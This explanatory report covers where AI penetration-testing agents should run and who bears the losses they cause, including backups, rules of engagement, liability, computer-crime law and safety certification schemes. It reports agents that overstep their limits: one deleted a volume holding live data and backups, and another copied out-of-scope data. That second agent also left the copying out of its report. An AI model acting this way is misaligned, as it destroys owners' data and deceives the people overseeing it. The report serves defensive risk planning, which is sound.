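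## Where should these agents run, and who answers for the damage?

The companies that sell testing agents disagree about whether to run them on live systems. AWS recommends running its agent, "or any penetration testing activity", only in pre-production environments such as staging. Ziegler says XBOW tests real production systems every day, though some of its customers use staging. CodeWall considers its tests safe for production but advises customers to start on staging, and Horizon3.ai supports both.

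### Live system or copy?

If an agent destroys a staging copy of an application, nobody loses anything, however careless the agent is. This matters because nobody can yet show that an agent's failure rate is near zero. AWS's reason for testing on staging is that a test can have unforeseen side effects in the application, and on staging a reset undoes them.

However, criminals attack the live system, and a staging copy never matches it exactly, so a test on the copy can miss real flaws. Staging may hold 200 invented customers, none with an account old enough to have the insecure password format the shop used in 2014. The live site may have a debugging page that someone turned on during an outage and forgot about. Staging also tends to use a dummy payment system and have no link to the warehouse.

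The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous Pentest Assurance Standard (APAS)* (2026) requires testers to state how the test environment differs from production. They can't present a staging test as coverage of production unless they have declared that the two match.

Ziegler also argues that yearly tests are too rare, since more than 48,000 software flaws became public in 2025. But the shop can update its staging copy and test that every day too, so this isn't a reason to test in production.

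Some owners can test only on live systems. A small shop may have no staging copy, and a gas utility can't build a second pipeline to test on. Outsiders who report flaws through HackerOne, as XBOW does, usually have access only to the live system.

For everyone else, Horizon3.ai's *Safety and Impact* sensibly suggests starting with staging where possible. An owner who starts on production should pick a single public-facing application and give the agent no login. Logins come later, beginning with the least privileged role. Withholding a login limits what the agent can do through the shop's ordinary pages, but it doesn't protect against flaws that need no login. The flaw in the upload page was one of these, and it gave the agent the web server's own privileges.

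### Is the copy really separate?

Developers often build staging by copying the live server and changing a few settings. Suppose the web shop's developer changed only the web address and the database name. Staging would still have the live password for the mail server, the live key for charging cards, and access to the folder where the live shop keeps its product pictures. An agent that emptied that folder on "staging" would delete the real pictures. Something similar happened at PocketOS, where an agent working on a test environment deleted a volume that held both the company's live data and its backups.

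The owner can check for this before the test. First, they can list every password, key and address in staging's settings and compare them with the live ones. Any match needs an explanation. Next, they can try connecting from the staging server to the live database and the live storage. Both attempts should fail. Finally, they can look up what each remaining key can do at the cloud provider, because a key created for one harmless purpose may also allow its user to delete disks.

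If staging holds a copy of real customer data, an agent can't destroy the original, but it can still expose the data. IANS reports that when Fan built a test application that leaked user passwords, AWS's agent copied the passwords into its findings instead of redacting them. Made-up customer data is safer, though it makes staging a little less like production.

### Backups the agent can't reach

An agent that takes over a server also gets its passwords, so none of those passwords should allow anyone to delete a backup. One way to do this is to have a separate backup machine log in to the shop's server and collect the copies, while the shop's server has no login to the backup machine. Another is to use storage that blocks everyone, including administrators, from deleting or changing a file before a set date.

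The owner should also restore a backup onto a spare machine before the test. This takes an afternoon and shows how long a restore takes and whether the backup contains the right files, since many backup jobs run every night but save the wrong folder.

A snapshot, a copy of a disk or database at one moment, gives the owner a recent state to return to. Taking one at the start of the test is easy, but one may not be enough. AWS says most of its agent's runs finish within 16 hours, so the opening snapshot could be up to 16 hours old by the end of such a run.

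Delayed deletion helps too. The storage provider hides a deleted disk and waits, say, a week before erasing it, so the owner can get it back. This works only if the agent can't also erase the hidden disk. Many applications have a weaker version, in which "deleting" a customer just marks the row as deleted. This offers no protection against an agent with direct access to the database, because dropping the table removes the marked rows too.

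Narrower database rights reduce the damage an agent can do with the privileges it inherits. The web shop's software has to read, add and change orders, but it hardly ever has to drop a table, so the owner can revoke that permission from its account. This doesn't affect daily use, and it also limits what a criminal could do after getting in by the same route. But the shop still needs to change orders, so the always-true condition could still cancel all of them. And in MySQL, a stored procedure normally runs with the privileges of the account that created it, so a call to `purge_test_data` could still empty the table unless the owner also revokes permission to call it.

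### What a dropped table costs

Suppose the web shop takes 100 orders an hour, day and night, at $50 each. An agent drops the `orders` table, someone notices at once, and a restore takes two hours. The shop can't take orders in the meantime, so it loses up to $10,000 in sales. (Some customers will come back later.)

With hourly snapshots, the latest one is half an hour old on average, so a restore loses about 50 orders, or 100 at worst. Staff can re-enter them by hand from the customers' confirmation emails and the payment processor's records. At ten minutes an order and $30 an hour, re-entering 50 orders takes a bit over eight hours and costs $250.

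Now suppose the last usable backup is three months old. The restore still takes two hours, but 216,000 orders are missing:

| | Hourly snapshots | Backup three months old |
|---|---|---|
| Sales lost during the restore | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Orders missing afterwards | 50 | 216,000 |
| Work to rebuild them | 8 hours | 36,000 hours |
| Cost of that work | $250 | $1,080,000 |
| Total | $10,250 | $1,090,000 |

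The 36,000 hours are about 20 years of full-time work for one person. In reality the shop would write a program to rebuild most of the orders, or give up on the older ones. But it would also have to deal with angry customers whose orders hadn't shipped yet, which the table doesn't include.

The age of the backup changes the break-even calculation. In the earlier example, 2% of tests contained a bad command and a test was worth $20,000. If every test with a bad command ended with a dropped orders table, the expected loss per test would be $205 with hourly snapshots and $21,800 with the old backup. With the same agent and failure rate, the test would be worth running with hourly snapshots but not with the old backup.

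In the example, someone notices the damage at once. A missing orders table is hard to overlook, but a command that changes the delivery address on old orders might go unnoticed for days. If the shop keeps only its latest 24 hourly snapshots and nobody notices for two days, every snapshot contains the damage. The owner should keep snapshots for longer than damage could plausibly go unnoticed, which probably means weeks.

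### While the test runs

CodeWall suggests running tests when traffic is low. Fewer customers are affected if something breaks then, but the people who can restore a database are asleep. A night-time test needs someone on call who has done the restore before. It may also need a firm end time, because a 16-hour run that begins at midnight lasts until four in the afternoon. AWS's agent has no scheduling feature, so a person has to start it.

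AWS, CodeWall and Horizon3.ai all let customers stop a test that is under way. This matters particularly with AWS's agent, because customers cannot preview what it will do. They can only watch the log and stop the run if they dislike what they see. Ziegler argues that nobody should rely on a person to notice a problem and stop the test in time. XBOW sells automatic checks as the alternative, but he is right about a single `DROP TABLE`, which finishes before anyone has read it. A stop button, like an automatic pause, works better against problems that build up gradually.

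Stopping an agent before the clean-up can also leave the program it uploaded on the shop's server, so the owner needs a list of everything the agent has created. Horizon3.ai warns that a "production-safe" test may still create accounts, submit posts or leave stored test inputs behind. Its product logs these items as they appear, so that people can remove whatever the automatic clean-up missed. Ideally, the software around the agent adds each item to the list before the agent creates it. Otherwise, a crash after an item is created but before it is listed leaves something on the server that nobody knows about.

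The full command log also matters for recovery. It records exactly when the damage happened, which the owner needs to know to pick the right snapshot. It can also show whether the agent caused the damage, since a real attacker or a careless employee may have been active the same night. To be reliable evidence of this, the log has to be stored where the agent can't edit it.

### What the rules of engagement should say

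NIST (2008) points testers to a rules-of-engagement template in the handbook by Scarfone and colleagues, written long before AI agents. Security Arsenal, a security company, warns that most existing testing contracts probably also predate these agents. It recommends amending them to cover human approval on production systems and liability for outages.

APAS goes into more detail. Testers have to declare the permitted hours, the emergency contacts and how quickly to notify them, the addresses that the agent works from, and whether the test may include irreversible actions. If they don't declare how reversible the agent's actions are, the standard treats the whole test as irreversible, which brings the strictest safety duties. For the web shop, rules along these lines might read:

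- The agent may read data and create its own test records. It needs approval from a named person to delete or change anything else, or to call a stored procedure.
- The test runs from 22:00 to 06:00, and the agent stops at 06:00 even if it hasn't finished.
- All traffic comes from two listed addresses, so that the shop's staff can tell the test from a real attack.
- If the site stops responding, the agent stops automatically, and the testing company phones the shop's on-call engineer within ten minutes.
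- The testing company doesn't change the model or its safeguards during the test without the owner's agreement.
- The testing company hands over the full log and the clean-up list, and the shop compares its row counts before and after.

The owner should also check that the product's settings match the rules. CodeWall's *Guardrails* describes two kinds of human approval, one before each phase of a test and one before risky commands. Both are off by default. If the owner turns on phase approval and nobody responds within 24 hours, CodeWall cancels the run, which is right because silence shouldn't count as permission.

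### Who carries the loss?

The owner usually bears most of the loss. Penetration testing contracts commonly require the client to confirm that it has permission for every system in scope and keeps backups, and cap the testing company's liability, often at the fee. Scarfone and colleagues recommend involving lawyers before any intrusive test, partly to settle clauses like these. If the cap were $20,000, the shop with the three-month-old backup would bear $1.07 million of its $1.09 million loss.

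A liability cap may not always hold. In the UK, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 lets a business limit its liability for damage caused by negligence only if the limit is reasonable. American courts generally enforce caps between businesses, though many states make exceptions for gross negligence. A testing company that let its agent delete tables on a live system without any check might have trouble enforcing its cap under either rule, but the shop would have to sue to challenge it.

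The owner may also have to answer to other people. AWS makes its customers responsible for having permission to test every system that the test may affect, which could include a payment processor they didn't intend to test. IANS advises customers not to assume that the vendor will take full responsibility, and to write down who is responsible for what before the first test. It also warns that harmful traffic may appear to come from the customer's own cloud account, in which case the first complaints would go to the shop.

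APAS explicitly does not create, transfer or cap liability, so it doesn't settle who answers for the damage. It does require a company that offers an agent's results as a substitute for a human test to name who is accountable for their accuracy. That would help an owner who relied on a false "no flaws found" result, but not one whose database the agent deleted.

A fairer contract would make each side pay for what it controls. The owner controls the backups, so it would bear any loss that a tested, day-old backup would have prevented. The testing company controls the agent, so it would pay for the rest up to the limit of its insurance, but that cap would not apply if the agent did something the rules of engagement forbade. Testing companies might not agree to this at current prices.

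### What the law says about accidents

In the United States and the United Kingdom, whether a deleted table is a crime depends mostly on whether the owner gave permission.

The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information, so a dropped table counts even if the owner has a backup. The act has three damage offences:

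| What the person does | Required state of mind about the damage |
|---|---|
| Sends a command that causes damage without authorisation | Intent |
| Intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and causes damage | Recklessness |
| Intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and causes damage and loss | None |

If an agent drops a database table on a server that the owner authorised it to attack, probably none of these offences apply. Nobody intended the damage, which rules out the offence in the first row, and the access was authorised, which rules out the other two.

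It's different if the agent moves into the payment processor's systems and crashes something there. The shop can't authorise an attack on someone else's computer, and under the last row it is no defence that the damage was an accident. Robert Morris lost his appeal on a similar point. The court held that the law, as then worded, required prosecutors to prove that he intended the unauthorised access but not that he intended the damage.

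Prosecutors would still have to show that a person intended the access. No court seems to have decided whether a testing company "intentionally" enters a computer when its agent picks the target against instructions. A prosecution over an honest mistake also looks unlikely. Since 2022, Justice Department policy has told prosecutors to decline cases of good-faith security research, defined partly as work carried out in a way designed to avoid harm.

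Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires permission for the act as well as for the access. Under section 3, a person commits an offence by doing an unauthorised act in relation to a computer, knowing that it is unauthorised, and either intending to impair the computer or its data or being reckless about it. So if the rules of engagement forbid deletions, running `DROP TABLE` is an unauthorised act even on an in-scope server. Causing an act counts as doing it, so a company can't avoid liability just by showing that the agent ran the command.

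The knowledge requirement protects most honest testers. A company whose agent drops a table against its instructions didn't know about the act when it happened, so it couldn't have known the act was unauthorised. The protection would be weaker for an operator who watched the agent propose a forbidden deletion and let it run. Section 3ZA, which is relevant to anyone testing a gas pipeline, has the same knowledge requirement. It covers acts that cause or risk serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security, and the maximum sentence in the worst cases is life imprisonment.

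An accident that isn't a crime can still lead to a lawsuit for breach of contract or negligence. For the web shop, a lawsuit is much more likely than a criminal charge.

### Standards and certificates

An owner who can't measure an agent's failure rate won't find it in any of the standards for AI penetration testing that several bodies published in 2026.

OWASP's standard for autonomous testing has 173 requirements in three tiers. The standard is still at version 0.1.0, and it launched in April, according to *OWASP APTS*, a guide from Astra, which sells security tests. According to OWASP's list of requirements (2026), even the lowest tier requires a kill switch, an automatic halt when the target looks unhealthy, and a check of the target's integrity after the test. But safeguards for production databases and the ability to roll back changes become mandatory only at the second tier. An owner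 who hears that a product meets the standard should therefore ask which tier it meets. They should also ask who checked, because OWASP has no certification body for the standard and lets companies assess themselves.

CREST, an industry body that accredits security testing companies, does use independent assessment. Simpson (2026) announced CREST's first accreditation for AI-enabled services on 28 July, along with a survey in which 69% of penetration testing providers said they already use AI. The penetration testing part is an optional addition to CREST's existing standard, and Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* lists the first ten companies to get it. CREST assesses how a company governs its use of AI, which is useful, but a well-governed company can still run an agent that drops database tables.

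APAS assesses whether an agent's evidence is truthful and usable, and it forbids anyone to present its certification as proof that the agent is safe. Nobody can get certified yet, because the companion documents don't exist. All four lead authors and contributors it names work for Terra Security, which sells AI penetration testing. One of its rules directly reduces risk. If reproducing a flaw would be destructive, such as by deleting another table, an evaluator may, under certain conditions, confirm the flaw from evidence the agent saved the first time.

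ACAP is the scheme closest to what the owner wants. CodeWall's *Adversarial Cyber Agent Proof* describes five safety gates that an agent must pass, whatever its score for finding flaws. The destructive-action gate forbids dropping tables, copying data in bulk and opening a reverse shell, a connection from the target back to the attacker that accepts commands. The other gates cover scope, prompt injection, honest reporting and knowing when to stop. According to CodeWall's *For AI Security Vendors*, the agent attacks disposable targets and fails immediately if it takes a single destructive action.

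ACAP is right to make safety a pass-or-fail gate. If it averaged safety with skill, an agent could make up for deleting a database by finding more flaws. CodeWall's *For CISOs & Procurement* gives the example of a commercial agent that scored 91% for its attacks but copied data from out-of-scope storage. The agent left this out of its report, but ACAP's separate monitoring recorded it, and the agent got no certificate. CodeWall doesn't name the agent, so outsiders can't check the story.

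The scheme itself warrants caution. CodeWall's documentation calls ACAP an independent certification framework and says CodeWall's own agent has passed. But CodeWall's *The Council* describes ACAP as "a CodeWall initiative today" and says the company intends to hand it over to an independent foundation once enough others take part. The council's founding members haven't yet ratified the safety criteria. CodeWall also claims that the certificate verifies its product's guardrails, while the council's page says agents must prove their restraint "without external guardrails". Testing an agent's own restraint is useful, but it can't show whether the external guardrails work.

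The ACAP tiers also have too few challenges to rule out occasional destructive actions, with 50 in the lowest tier and 100 in the highest. By the rule of three, a clean run through 100 challenges is compatible with a destructive action rate of about 3%, and a clean run through 50 with a rate of about 6%. CodeWall also allows unlimited attempts while the scheme is in private beta. An agent that does something destructive in one challenge out of 50 on average has a 36% chance of getting through the lowest tier cleanly on its first try, and a 74% chance of doing so at least once in three tries.

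A sample certificate on CodeWall's site is valid for a year. At the recent pace of model releases, the testing company could replace the underlying model six or seven times before the certificate expires. APAS handles this better, because a change of model invalidates every affected claim until someone has checked the new model.
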